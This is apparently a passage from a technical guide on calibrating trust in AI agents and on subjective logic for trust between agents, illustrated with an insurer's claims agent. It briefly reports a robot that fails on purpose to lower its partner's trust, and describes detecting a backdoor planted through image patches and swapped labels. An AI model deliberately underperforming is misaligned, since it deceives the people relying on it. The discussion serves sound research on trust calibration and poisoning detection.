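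The insurer could require this only for storm claims. At the rates in the weighted trial, storms account for 100 of every 1,000 claims but 12 of the agent's 27 expected errors, so she would review a tenth of the files first and cover nearly half of the errors. This works only because the insurer already knows which claims the agent is more likely to get wrong.

Another approach is to train people about an AI's limitations. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) lists this alongside giving them information and prompting them to think, but warns that none of these approaches is certain to work. In one study it describes, showing people each step of a language model's work made them more critical but also overloaded them, and the human-AI team performed no better.

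Most of these remedies aim to make people more careful, which is the wrong change for anyone who already trusts the system too little. *The Decision to Verify* reports that some people hesitate to accept predictions even from models that are substantially more accurate than humans, and that explanations did not resolve this hesitation. A theft handler who redoes every file needs to see the agent's record on thefts, because a general warning about AI would only reinforce her habit.

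### Measuring the gap while people work

A system that could detect over-trust as it happened might warn only the people who needed it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to do this. After each answer it estimates how far the user trusts it and compares this with an estimate of how trustworthy it is:

gap = human trust estimate − machine trustworthiness estimate

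The system classes the user as over-trusting if the gap rises above a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, and as under-trusting if the gap falls equally far below zero.

The human estimate uses subjective logic to combine the user's behaviour with their ratings. Whether the user accepts or rejects an answer counts for about 85% of the estimate, and the ratings count for the rest. The machine estimate came from an observer, who sometimes added instructions, hidden from the participants, that made the chatbot's answer worse or better. The observer judged how good or bad each change was for trustworthiness, and the software turned these judgements into a score.

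Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. In one session, the observer introduced a flaw that lowered the machine score from 0.73 to 0.49. The participant's trust estimate was 0.88, so the gap between the two widened to 0.38. One step later, after the participant had rated the flawed answer, the trust estimate dropped to 0.65. The machine score always changes before the user has seen the answer, so some of the recorded over-trust comes only from this delay.

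The human trust estimate did not change after 16 of the 25 degradations, even after a delay. Participants may have missed these degradations or thought them unimportant, but the estimate cannot be used to tell which.

Over-trusting users saw the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When this warning appeared on its own, the trust estimate stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. This is consistent with people ignoring a fixed message they see repeatedly. The warning may still have been useful, since someone who checks the answer because of it and finds nothing wrong has no reason to change their rating.

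Corrections look far more effective because they narrowed the gap in all six over-trust cases. But the system treats a correction as positive evidence about the machine, so each correction automatically raises the machine score. Suppose a user's trust is 0.80 and the machine score is 0.60. A correction raises the score to 0.75, and the user, pleased with the better answer, now trusts the chatbot at 0.85. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10, even though the user trusts the chatbot more than before. The human estimate rose in three of the six real cases.

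Nobody measured whether the chatbot's reliability rose as much as its score. The observers supplied the evidence, and the researchers converted it into a score using numbers they had chosen but not tested against real performance. The six cases therefore do not show that corrections improve calibration. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot establish causes, but still propose using corrections for over-trust in the next version. If designers choose actions by whether they narrow the gap between trust and the score, they will favour anything that raises the score, including an observer's generosity.

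### Repairing trust after a failure

Trust repair means restoring trust after a system has failed. Ding and colleagues cite work by De Visser and colleagues, who named explanation and correction as its main strategies. An explanation may change only how the person feels about the answer. In the chatbot sessions, explanations that added background without making the answer more correct still raised the human trust estimate in 7 out of 10 cases. Corrections raised it in 5 out of 9 cases and lowered it in 3, perhaps because they revealed flaws that the participant had missed. Someone who judged the two methods only by the trust they restored would therefore prefer these explanations, even though they didn't improve the answers' correctness.

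Whether repairing trust is a good idea depends on where trust stood before the failure and how far it fell. Suppose a handler expected the agent to be right on 97% of storm claims, when it is right on 88%. After it wrongly refuses claims for two damaged roofs, she lowers her estimate to 85%, which is three points too low. A persuasive apology that brought her back to 97% would leave her estimate nine points too high.

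The same two refusals may also have lowered her trust in the agent on theft claims to 85%, although it is right on those 99% of the time. The insurer should try to restore that trust, ideally by showing her the agent's results for theft claims. A general reassurance that the agent is "performing well" would raise her trust in it on both kinds of claim, when an increase is warranted only for thefts.

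The insurer also needs to know why the agent failed. If it refused the roof claims because pages were missing from the scanned policy, engineers can make it stop whenever a page is missing, then test the new version on old files. Handlers then have a reason to trust it again, as far as the test results support. Until someone finds the cause, it is safer to trust the agent less, because it may fail in the same way on the next roof claim.

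The agent's account of a failure is poor evidence of the cause. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who got four wrong answers out of four, with feedback, knew the assistant was unreliable but could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error at 5.7 as an explanation and deliberate instructions to mislead at 5.9. Flattery was also the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. A language model can apologize graciously for any mistake, whether or not it will make the same mistake again, so handlers should get the explanation from whoever investigated the failure.

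Efforts to raise trust can go wrong even when nothing has failed. Ding and colleagues set their chatbot's initial trustworthiness score to 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.66, and the system classed all 15 of them as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. It has a standard message telling such users that it performs well in general and that they can rely on it. But a general knowledge score gives a lawyer with an employment dispute little reason to rely on the chatbot.

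## How does subjective logic represent trust between agents?

A single probability, such as the initial score of 0.925 that Ding and colleagues gave their chatbot, does not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one claims agent has handled 8 claims, all acceptably, and another has handled 198, 179 of them acceptably. The Beta calculation gives both an expected success rate of exactly 0.9. But the first agent might be nearly perfect or quite poor, while the second very probably fails on about one claim in ten. A program that receives only the figure 0.9 cannot distinguish between the two agents.

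Subjective logic distinguishes not knowing how likely something is from knowing that its probability is 0.5. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist at the University of Oslo, has developed it since the 1990s as a way to calculate with beliefs that rest on incomplete evidence. Jøsang (2007), in *Probabilistic Logic under Uncertainty*, points out that a single probability cannot express "I don't know". A probability of 0.5 means that something happens half the time, which is quite informative. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, compares the chance that a fair coin lands heads with the chance that a planet in some solar system has life. Someone might answer 0.5 to both, but would have good grounds only for the coin.

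### Four numbers instead of one

An opinion in subjective logic consists of four numbers, (b, d, u, a). Belief b is the weight in favour of a statement, disbelief d is the weight against it, and uncertainty u is the weight assigned to neither for lack of evidence. These three sum to 1. The base rate a is the probability of the statement without evidence about the particular case. An agent is anything that holds an opinion, such as a person, a program or a sensor.

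Anyone who needs a single figure can calculate the projected probability:

P = b + au

The opinion about the fair coin is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Someone who knows nothing about the planet might hold the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Both project to a probability of 0.5, but uncertainty is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

If the evidence consists of r good and s bad results, the opinion follows from the counts:

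b = r/(r + s + 2)

d = s/(r + s + 2)

u = 2/(r + s + 2)

With a base rate of 1/2, some possible records for a claims agent give these opinions:

| Good results | Bad results | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.90 |
| 179 | 19 | 0.895 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
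| 197 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.98 |

In subjective logic, "uncertainty" means only a shortage of evidence. An agent with 99 good and 99 bad results has an uncertainty of just 0.01 because its success rate is well established, even though nobody can say whether it will get the next claim right. Jøsang, Cho and Chen's *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* calls missing evidence vacuity and conflicting evidence dissonance. An insurer can reduce vacuity by running more trials. If the problem is dissonance, the insurer would do better to find out what the 99 failed claims have in common.

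### The base rate and the constant 2

The 2 in the formulas stands for the one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in Beta updating. With a base rate of 1/2, the projected probability therefore equals the Beta average. Any other base rate divides the two imaginary cases unevenly. If comparable agents succeed on 90% of claims, the insurer can set a to 0.9, which amounts to 1.8 imaginary successes and 0.2 failures. The agent with eight good results then has a projected probability of 0.98 instead of 0.90. The figure for the agent with 197 good results out of 200 barely changes.

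Jøsang illustrates the base rate with a stranger who walks into a clinic. The doctor knows nothing about this patient but can use statistics on how common a particular infection is, so it would be absurd to put the chance of that infection at one half.

The constant also determines how quickly uncertainty falls. Jøsang's conference tutorial *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (2016) explains that a constant of 2 produces a uniform prior when there are two outcomes, and that a larger value would make the calculation insensitive to new observations. With a constant of 20, eight good results would leave uncertainty at 0.71 instead of 0.20. But with a constant of 2, the base rate never counts for more than two cases, no matter how much research went into it, so an insurer with strong evidence from earlier products has to enter that evidence as additional results.

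A projected probability can come entirely from the base rate. In one of Jøsang's examples, an intelligence analyst uses a country's troop movements to form an opinion about three possible plans. "No aggression" is the most likely, with a probability of 0.54, even though its belief is zero. That probability is the base rate of 0.70 multiplied by the uncertainty of 0.77. The limited evidence supports a minor operation (belief 0.16) or an invasion (0.07), which a general who saw only the probabilities might not realize.

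Subjective logic takes its idea of uncommitted weight from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976. In that theory, an observer can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For a statement that is either true or false, the weight on "true or false" is the uncertainty u. The theory summarises the evidence as belief (b) and plausibility (b + u), which some people read as lower and upper bounds on the probability that the statement is true. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* rejects that reading. The true probability can be lower than b. For example, eight good results and no bad ones give a belief of 0.8, but an agent that succeeds only 70% of the time still has about a 6% chance of producing that record. Jøsang also added base rates, which Dempster-Shafer theory lacks.

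### Weakening a report

Suppose a second insurer uses a program, A, to decide whether each claim goes to the claims agent, X, or to a human handler. The first insurer's testing program, B, reports that its trial of X produced 197 good results and 3 bad ones. A has compared eight of B's earlier reports with what happened later, and all eight were accurate. A's opinion of B's reports is therefore (0.8, 0, 0.2), with a base rate of 1/2.

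Trust discounting weakens B's opinion of X according to how far A trusts B. Let (b₁, d₁, u₁) be A's opinion of B's reports and (b₂, d₂, u₂) be B's opinion of X. The rule that Jøsang gives first is

b = b₁b₂

d = b₁d₂

u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

A's derived opinion of X is about (0.780, 0.012, 0.208), with B's base rate for X. Its projected probability is 0.88, compared with 0.98 for B's own opinion.

Under this rule, A's disbelief in B adds to A's uncertainty about X, not to A's disbelief in X. If B's reports are worthless, A has learned nothing about X, which may still be excellent. In Jøsang's example, a listener holds the opinion (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) about a source's reports. If the source recommends something with the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the listener's opinion of it should be (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is close to complete ignorance.

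He also defines a rule for sources that consistently state the opposite of what they believe. Under this rule, the same recommendation would produce (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), so praise counts against the thing praised. The ordinary rule is better for a salesman who praises good and bad products alike, because his praise is uninformative rather than reliably false.

Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, use a different rule, which Jøsang's 2013 draft also includes as an alternative. It discounts by the projected probability of A's trust in B, P₁ = b₁ + a₁u₁:

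b = P₁b₂

d = P₁d₂

u = 1 − P₁(b₂ + d₂)

Here P₁ is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9, and the result is noticeably more favourable to X:

| Opinion of X | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own | 0.975 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| A's, discounting by belief | 0.780 | 0.012 | 0.208 | 0.88 |
| A's, discounting by projected probability | 0.878 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.93 |

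The answers differ because A has 0.2 uncertainty about B. Discounting by belief counts none of that 0.2 as trust in B, while discounting by projected probability counts half of it, because the base rate is 1/2.

Jøsang illustrates the appeal of the second rule, discounting by projected probability, with the example of a stranger who arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person he meets to recommend a car mechanic. The stranger has no evidence about this person, so if he discounts by belief, he must ignore the advice completely, which seems wrong in such a town. But if the base rate for honesty is 0.99 and the person recommends a mechanic with complete certainty, discounting by projected probability gives the stranger a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of only 0.01, although he knows nothing about his adviser. Jøsang finds this counterintuitive too. He calls discounting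 by belief "safe and conservative" and suggests that a cautious user might apply the other rule only to the last link in a chain of advice.

Both rules remain in use. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives the belief-based one. The name "uncertainty favouring" refers to the belief-based rule in the 2013 draft but to the projected-probability rule in the 2015 paper, so comparing trust values from two systems requires checking their formulas.

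### Good reporters and good workers

A's eight checks concerned B's reports, so they are no evidence that B could review a claim itself. In his tutorial, Jøsang calls trust in someone's advice "referral trust" and trust in their ability to do the job "functional trust". In his example, Bob has shown Alice that he knows about car maintenance, and Eric has shown Bob that he is a good mechanic. Alice can come to trust Eric with her car on Bob's advice, without trusting Bob to repair it.

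In a valid chain, the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. X's 197 good reviews are some evidence about X's next review but very little evidence about whether X could judge other agents. Similarly, when a developer has one language model grade another, the grader's high score on the task itself doesn't show that it is a good grader.

Trust weakens as a chain gets longer. Suppose A receives the trial results from another program, C, which received them from B. A's opinion of C's reports and C's opinion of B's are both (0.8, 0, 0.2). Discounting by belief at each step leaves A with an opinion of about (0.624, 0.010, 0.366). One more such link would raise uncertainty to roughly one half, even though the first insurer's trial was just as thorough.

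### Adding experience to reports

A has also sent X 18 claims directly, and the results were all good, so its opinion from experience is (0.9, 0, 0.1). It now has two opinions of X and needs to combine them. Cumulative fusion, which suits independent evidence, does this as follows, where the subscripts now stand for the two opinions of X:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

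u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Fusing A's own opinion with B's report, discounted by belief, gives about (0.923, 0.004, 0.072), with a projected probability of 0.96. This leaves A less uncertain than either source would alone.

The formulas look complicated, but they only add up evidence. Any opinion with some uncertainty can be turned back into counts, with r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. B's discounted report is worth about 7.5 good results and 0.1 bad ones. Adding A's 18 good results makes 25.5 good and 0.1 bad, and the usual mapping turns these counts into the fused opinion:

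25.5 / (25.5 + 0.1 + 2) ≈ 0.923

After the discount, the 200 claims B tested carry less than half the weight of A's 18. If A had discounted by projected probability instead, B's report would have counted as about 16 results, and the fused opinion would have been (0.938, 0.007, 0.055). *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) proposes a version of subjective logic that applies the discount directly to the evidence counts.

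### When two reports are really one

Adding counts is right only if the sources observed different things. Jøsang imagines two sensors that watch the same process. If they watch at different times, their observations add up. If they watch at the same time, he recommends averaging fusion, which takes the mean of the evidence:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

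Suppose two handlers check the same 18 recommendations from X. One accepts all 18, and the other accepts 16. Averaging gives 17 good results and 1 bad, or the opinion (0.85, 0.05, 0.10). Cumulative fusion would give 34 good and 2 bad, as if X had reviewed 36 claims. With three handlers, the insurer should average all three opinions at once. If it averages two and then averages the result with the third, the third handler's opinion gets half the total weight.

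In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, adding jurors does not make a verdict more certain, because every juror has heard the same evidence. Yet *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses cumulative fusion to combine labels from people who labelled the same example in a dataset, after discounting each label for the person's reliability. The two choices are compatible because they suit different questions. If an insurer wants to know whether claimants find a refusal fair, ten claimants provide ten observations. But ten handlers who use the same photograph to judge whether wind damaged a roof add no evidence beyond that photograph.

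Shared evidence is harder to spot when it comes through separate advisers. Jøsang warns that two who appear independent may both have taken their opinion from a third. Suppose B and C each report the 200-case trial as their own, and A trusts both at (0.8, 0, 0.2). If A discounts each report by belief and fuses the results cumulatively, its opinion of X is (0.871, 0.013, 0.116). The second report has lowered A's uncertainty about X from 0.208 to 0.116, although it contained nothing new. B and C can prevent this by naming the original source. A can then use their advice to decide how far to trust that source, and count its opinion of X once.

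Sources can also contradict each other. If C reported that X had failed most of its trial, A would have reason to think that at least one of the two sources was unreliable. In such cases, Jøsang and colleagues propose revising the trust in the sources before fusing their reports.

If A later discovers that B tested the wrong version of X, it can remove B's contribution, but only if it kept a record of what B contributed. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) derives the formulas for this by rearranging those for fusion. A subtracts B's 7.5 good and 0.1 bad results and is left with its own 18.

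### A machine's opinion of a person

A also has to decide which handler should get the claims it doesn't send to X. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) calls a machine's belief in the trustworthiness of a human teammate "artificial trust". Like a person's trust in a machine, it can be too high or too low.

Artificial trust differs from a machine's estimate of how far a person trusts it. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* estimated its human partner's trust in it while they cleared a table together. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and it sometimes failed on purpose when its partner trusted it too much for the team to do well. A, by contrast, needs its own opinion of the handler.

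Centeio Jorge and colleagues call a person's internal qualities krypta. A machine cannot observe these directly, so it must infer them from the person's behaviour, which they call manifesta. They also separate beliefs about competence from beliefs about willingness. For example, a handler who returns a storm claim unopened may not know how to assess roofs, or she may have forty other files. A count of failed tasks would not distinguish these explanations. Agent A could instead keep one opinion on whether her decisions are right and another on whether she takes on the work she is sent.

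Suppose the base rate for correct decisions among the insurer's handlers is 0.9. One experienced handler has got 17 storm claims right and 3 wrong, so A's opinion of her is (0.773, 0.136, 0.091, 0.9). A new handler has no record, so A's opinion of him is (0, 0, 1, 0.9). The projected probabilities are 0.85 for her and 0.90 for him. If A ranked them by projected probability alone, it would assign the next storm claim to the new handler, despite having no evidence about him. That may be the better choice if the base rate applies to newcomers. But the uncertainty of 1 is a reason to have a supervisor check his first few decisions, which would protect claimants and give A some evidence.

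As with trust in the claims agent, A needs a separate opinion for each kind of task. The qualities that matter also change with the task. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that ability may be enough on an assembly line, whereas a rescue team may have to make moral decisions that also require integrity. When work is temporary or urgent, there may be no time to build a record, so people rely on "swift trust", which they base on general information at first and adjust as they go. In subjective logic, the base rate can provide a similar starting point.

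Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat delegation as a separate decision that also depends on risk and urgency, so even a well-founded opinion does not settle it. In an emergency, a rescuer might let someone carry a victim even if the rescuer would not trust that person with the job when there was time to do it themselves. Likewise, A might assign a burst pipe to a handler with a middling record if a family's kitchen would otherwise keep flooding until Monday.

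These methods are largely untried. Centeio Jorge and colleagues list several ways to calculate internal qualities from behaviour, and report that nobody has successfully tested any of them for estimating people's trustworthiness during interaction. One foreseeable difficulty is that A's decisions affect what evidence it receives. If a handler gets her first two storm claims wrong and A stops sending her any, it will never observe any improvement. The insurer could prevent this by having A send every handler an occasional storm claim and having a supervisor check the result.

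A person's reliability can also change faster than their record does. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) expects each teammate's trust, human or robot, to vary during a mission as the situation changes. It proposes measuring indirect signs of trust continuously and adapting the robot's behaviour to them, while leaving room for people to take responsibility for value judgements. When a handler is on her fiftieth file on the night of a gale, A can learn little from her accuracy last year, so A should also consider how long she has been working.

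## Are the trust values that subjective logic produces sound?

Program A, which decides where the second insurer's claims go, has found eight of B's earlier reports accurate, so its opinion of B's reports is (0.8, 0, 0.2). If A discounts by belief, this limits what it can learn from B about the claims agent X. Even if B were completely certain that X is good, A's opinion of X would be only (0.8, 0, 0.2), which is equivalent to 8 good results and no bad ones. If B has watched X handle N claims, all acceptably, its report is worth

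8N / (N + 10)

good results to A. A trial of 20 claims is worth 5.3 results, a trial of 200 is worth 7.6, and a trial of a million is worth just under 8.

### Multiplying opinions or evidence

In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, Boris Škorić, Sebastiaan de Hoogh and Nicola Zannone object that discounting discards almost all of B's evidence, however large B's trial. (They put the most that can remain at a quarter of A's evidence about B, which would be 2 results, but their own conversion formula gives 8.) They attribute the problem to a mismatch between cumulative fusion, which adds evidence, and discounting, which multiplies opinions. As a result, the outcome can depend on which operation comes first.

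In one example, Bob tests on Monday and again on Tuesday whether chocolate has medicinal qualities, and tells Alice what he found. Alice's uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts each day's opinion and then fuses them, but 0.449 if she fuses them first and then discounts the result, although Bob's evidence is the same.

B can therefore get around the ceiling by splitting its evidence across several reports. Suppose X had handled all 200 trial claims acceptably. A single report of the trial counts as 7.6 good results for A, but 20 reports of 10 claims each count as 4 good results apiece, or 80 in total. Jøsang's method avoids this by requiring each trust link to appear only once in the calculation, so A has to fuse B's reports before discounting them.

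Škorić and colleagues propose discounting the evidence itself, in a version they call evidence-based subjective logic. If B reports r good and s bad results, A counts

g × r good results and g × s bad results

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on A's trust in B. One choice for g is A's belief in B, which is 0.8. B's actual trial of 197 good and 3 bad results then counts as 157.6 good and 2.4 bad. A's opinion of X becomes (0.973, 0.015, 0.012), and sending the results in instalments makes no difference.

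The researchers compared the methods on a chain of advisers, the last of whom had 10 good and 90 bad results. Ordinary discounting passed on the equivalent of 0.03 good and 0.28 bad results, while the evidence-based rule passed on 4.2 and 37.5. When they raised the bad results from 90 to 900, the amount passed on rose to only 0.32 under ordinary discounting, but to 375 under the evidence-based rule.

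However, the evidence-based rule can almost erase doubt about the early links in a chain. The first adviser in this test had a record of 400 good and 300 bad results. If we repeat the calculation with a perfect first adviser, the final figures hardly change. Advisers in the middle of the chain had 500 good results each, so they look almost fully trustworthy even after a heavy discount.

### Should a doubtful source have limited influence?

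*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) argues that if a sensor has a history of failures, nobody should believe its report more strongly than they believe in the sensor, even when the report is completely certain. Škorić and colleagues reply that complete certainty represents an infinite amount of evidence, and a fraction of an infinite amount is still infinite.

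That reply assumes that B has the evidence it claims. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on what could be wrong with B's report. If B occasionally loses or garbles an individual result, it makes sense to count 80% of its results. But if B tested the wrong version of X, the whole report is worthless and a larger trial would not help.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that B's report is worthless, and that A would then consider every success rate for X equally likely. The correct answer can be calculated directly and compared with the two discounting rules:

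| Method | Expected success rate of X | Chance that X fails on more than half of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 0.88 | 10% |
| Discounting by belief | 0.88 | 0.4% |
| Evidence-based discounting | 0.98 | Practically zero |

Discounting by belief gets the average right, which supports the case for a ceiling. But it badly understates the chance that X is terrible, because X is either a very good agent or an unknown one, and a single opinion has to blend these two possibilities into one Beta distribution.

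The general problem, according to Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2013), is that subjective logic's operators are designed to match the average of the correct distribution, but most do not explicitly account for its spread. The uncertainty in the result can therefore lose its statistical meaning. They developed replacements that also match the spread, but these are for deduction, a different operation that draws a conclusion from a premise and a rule.

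To decide about one ordinary claim, A can use the average from belief discounting. Before sending X thousands of claims, A should separately consider what happens if B's report is worthless. A could also ask B for the trial files and check a sample, which would reduce the doubt instead of just representing it.

### Chains, copies and loops

A chain of advice can also fail because each link involves trust about a different matter. A may trust C's advice about claims agents, while C trusts B because B has accurately predicted how fast such agents work. The formula will still produce an opinion about whether X makes fair decisions. Škorić and colleagues mention a related mistake in other reputation systems, which treat people who deal honestly as honest raters too.

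Jøsang deals with that mistake by distinguishing trust in someone's advice from trust in their work. But advisers in the chain may still mean different things by a "good" result. B might count any refusal that the policy permits as good, while A also wants the claimant to understand it. Someone has to compare their criteria before A uses the chain.

Copied reports are a problem even when everyone uses the same criteria, because uncertainty tends towards zero as cumulative fusion combines more opinions, as *Subjective Logic Encodings* notes. If 20 advisers reported B's trial as their own, and A trusted each as much as it trusts B, A's uncertainty about X would fall to 0.013, almost as low as B's own 0.010.

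Using each trust link only once prevents some double counting, but this is impossible in some networks. Jøsang and colleagues proposed removing the least certain links until it becomes possible, which discards information. A later method splits a shared link into several parts, but it doesn't work if the network contains a loop, for example if B's opinion of C depends on C's opinion of B.

Evidence-based subjective logic handles loops by repeating the calculation until the trust values settle. Škorić and colleagues tried this on records of 44,796 interactions in a file-sharing network, whose 10,364 members they grouped into 200 clusters. With belief as the discount factor, the values settled after 47 rounds. A similar calculation with ordinary discounting had not settled to the same precision after 1,000 rounds. The test shows that the method is practical, but not that its trust values are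 right, because nobody knew how trustworthy the members really were.

The evidence-based method also lets A reuse its trust in B for several reports without counting that trust as evidence about X. But if two advisers pass on the same trial without naming its source, the method still counts that trial twice.

### The dispute over fusion

Jean Dezert and colleagues have challenged the fusion rules on more basic grounds. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes their main objection as resolved because Jøsang's book on subjective logic clearly states which probability distribution each opinion represents.

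That is a good answer for cumulative fusion, because the rule adds up the results behind independent opinions. Even Škorić and colleagues, who reject the discounting rule, consider this fusion rule well founded. They derive it from simple requirements, for example that uncertainty is complete without evidence and approaches zero as evidence accumulates.

The answer is weaker for other fusion rules. With some, including a weighted one, the result depends on which sources are combined first. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* therefore defines versions that combine all the sources at once. This makes the results consistent, but a designer still has to justify the choice of rule.

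### A test on simulated agents

Cerutti and colleagues compared Jøsang's rules with four alternatives in networks of 50 simulated agents. Each agent had a randomly chosen probability of answering truthfully. Agents first asked their neighbours between 2 and 29 questions with known answers and formed opinions from the results. One agent then explored the network, asking others about agents it had never met. An agent that didn't tell the truth gave a random opinion. Over 12,500 explorations, the researchers compared the explorer's opinions with each agent's real truthfulness.

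The best alternative had a median error of 0.141 in its expected probability, compared with 0.144 for Jøsang's rules. The other three alternatives had larger median errors than Jøsang's rules. The distance between the whole opinion and an ideal one was 0.415 for the best alternative and 0.585 for Jøsang's rules.

The reported improvements of 5% and 56% come from a statistical test that ranks the differences. The median errors fell by about 2% and 29%. The larger improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because the ideal opinion has zero uncertainty, and a rule can get closer to it just by assigning less uncertainty, whether or not the evidence justifies that.

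Each alternative also came with a different fusion rule, so the test can't isolate the effect of discounting. The best alternative and the standard rules were nearly equal for choosing whom to believe. The study did not include the evidence-based version, which came later.

### Where the numbers come from

The numbers A puts into the rules matter more than the rules themselves. Someone else could repeat A's eight checks of B's reports and get the same counts. Many systems instead start with a rating, and a designer has to decide how much evidence it represents.

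Suppose a manager tells A that X is "about 80% reliable" and that he is "fairly confident". One designer translates this into an uncertainty of 0.2, and another into 0.02. A then adds its own 18 good results:

| Designer's choice | Manager's opinion | Equivalent results | Expected success rate after A adds its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | 7 good, 1 bad | 0.93 |
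| Uncertainty of 0.02 | (0.79, 0.19, 0.02) | 79 good, 19 bad | 0.83 |

If A requires a success rate of at least 0.90, the first designer's version of A will use X and the second's won't. The decision depends on how each designer interpreted the word "fairly", even if both versions calculate their answers to six decimal places. A third designer might set the uncertainty to zero, which means infinite evidence. A's own results would then have no effect, however many it collected.

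Formulas that convert ratings can also hide what the rater meant. In the chatbot that Ding and colleagues built, the formula's constants gave a flaw the observer rated mildest a weight of 0.38 against the chatbot, and one rated worst a weight of only 0.50.

### Trust inside a neural network

*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) applies subjective logic to each layer of a neural network. The system runs beside the network and assigns an opinion to each input, internal weight and output. At each neuron, it discounts the opinion of each input by the opinion of the weight applied to that input, then averages the results. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the prediction.

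The final opinion is about whether reliable evidence supports the prediction, not how likely the prediction is to be correct. Some of the evidence comes from outside, as opinions about the inputs and the labels in the training data. The rest comes from training, which repeatedly corrects the network's weights. The system counts corrections below a chosen threshold as good results and larger ones as bad, and takes into account the trust placed in the labels.

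The threshold has a large effect on the trust score. In a test on breast cancer data, Ouattara and colleagues treated all the training data as fully trusted, and the network classified 97% of test cases correctly. Its trust score was 0.62 with a threshold of 0.01 and 0.88 with a threshold of 0.1, although the threshold does not affect the predictions. They therefore advise users to establish a normal score for each network and look for drops from it.

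Such drops can reveal problems that accuracy does not show. The researchers tampered with a third of the images in a set of handwritten digits, adding a small patch and swapping the labels of 6s and 9s. The trained network still recognised clean 3s and clean 6s about equally well, at 98.0% and 97.6%, but its trust scores were 0.88 for the 3s and 0.50 for the 6s. The low score was a warning, because the network misread 99% of 6s that carried the patch. However, the researchers had told the system which patches and labels to distrust during training. The gap remained when the system estimated its trust in the test images from the training data, with scores of 0.78 for the 3s and 0.50 for the 6s.

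In another experiment, they gave the system no information about the labels and changed some of them at random:

| Labels changed | Test accuracy | Trust score | Labels that contradicted the network's confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% | 0.998 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 94.7% | 0.682 | 9.9% |
| 30% | 93.7% | 0.682 | 28.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 0.681 | 46.1% |

The trust score showed that something was wrong, but not how much was wrong. It fell steadily with the number of changed labels only when the researchers entered the true share of changed labels in the opinions about the labels, so the score partly reflected their own input. Counting contradictory labels was simpler and nearly recovered the true share. But it requires access to the training data, which an insurer that buys a finished model may not have.

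The system could also tell pictures of clothes from the digits it was trained on, with an AUC of 0.975. A simple check for unusual pixel values did better, at 1.000, without passing any opinions through the network. When the researchers trained on clothes and tested with digits, the simple check fell to 0.481, slightly worse than chance. The full system scored 0.781, but the network's ordinary confidence score did slightly better, at 0.805. On photographs of traffic signs, the pixel check scored 0.545. Passing opinions through the network was more useful for finding faults in its training than for spotting unfamiliar images.

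### Opinions and plain reputation scores

A Beta reputation model is much simpler. It counts each agent's good and bad results and uses the Beta formula to calculate an expected success rate. As Kaplan and colleagues explain, each opinion corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution, given the base rate and the constant. The two methods therefore contain the same information about an agent that A has observed directly. They differ only when A discounts reports or combines opinions in other ways.

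Keeping uncertainty separate is an advantage over a single score, though, if A can wait for more evidence or has to make a long commitment. The agents with 8 good results out of 8 and 179 out of 198 both have an expected success rate of 0.9, so for one ordinary claim it makes no difference which A chooses. But suppose the insurer wants to sign a one-year contract and cannot accept a failure rate above 15%. Starting from a uniform prior, the first agent has a 23% chance of exceeding this limit, and the second only about 2%. The insurer should test the first agent further before signing. It could reach the same conclusion from the counts alone, so it doesn't need the rest of subjective logic for this decision.

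Neither method by itself detects when an agent changes. Suppose X handles 1,000 claims acceptably and then, after an update or tampering, gets the next 50 wrong. Its expected success rate is still 0.95, and its uncertainty is only 0.002. If A counted only the last 100 results, the expected rate would be 0.50, but A would then never have more than 100 results to judge from.

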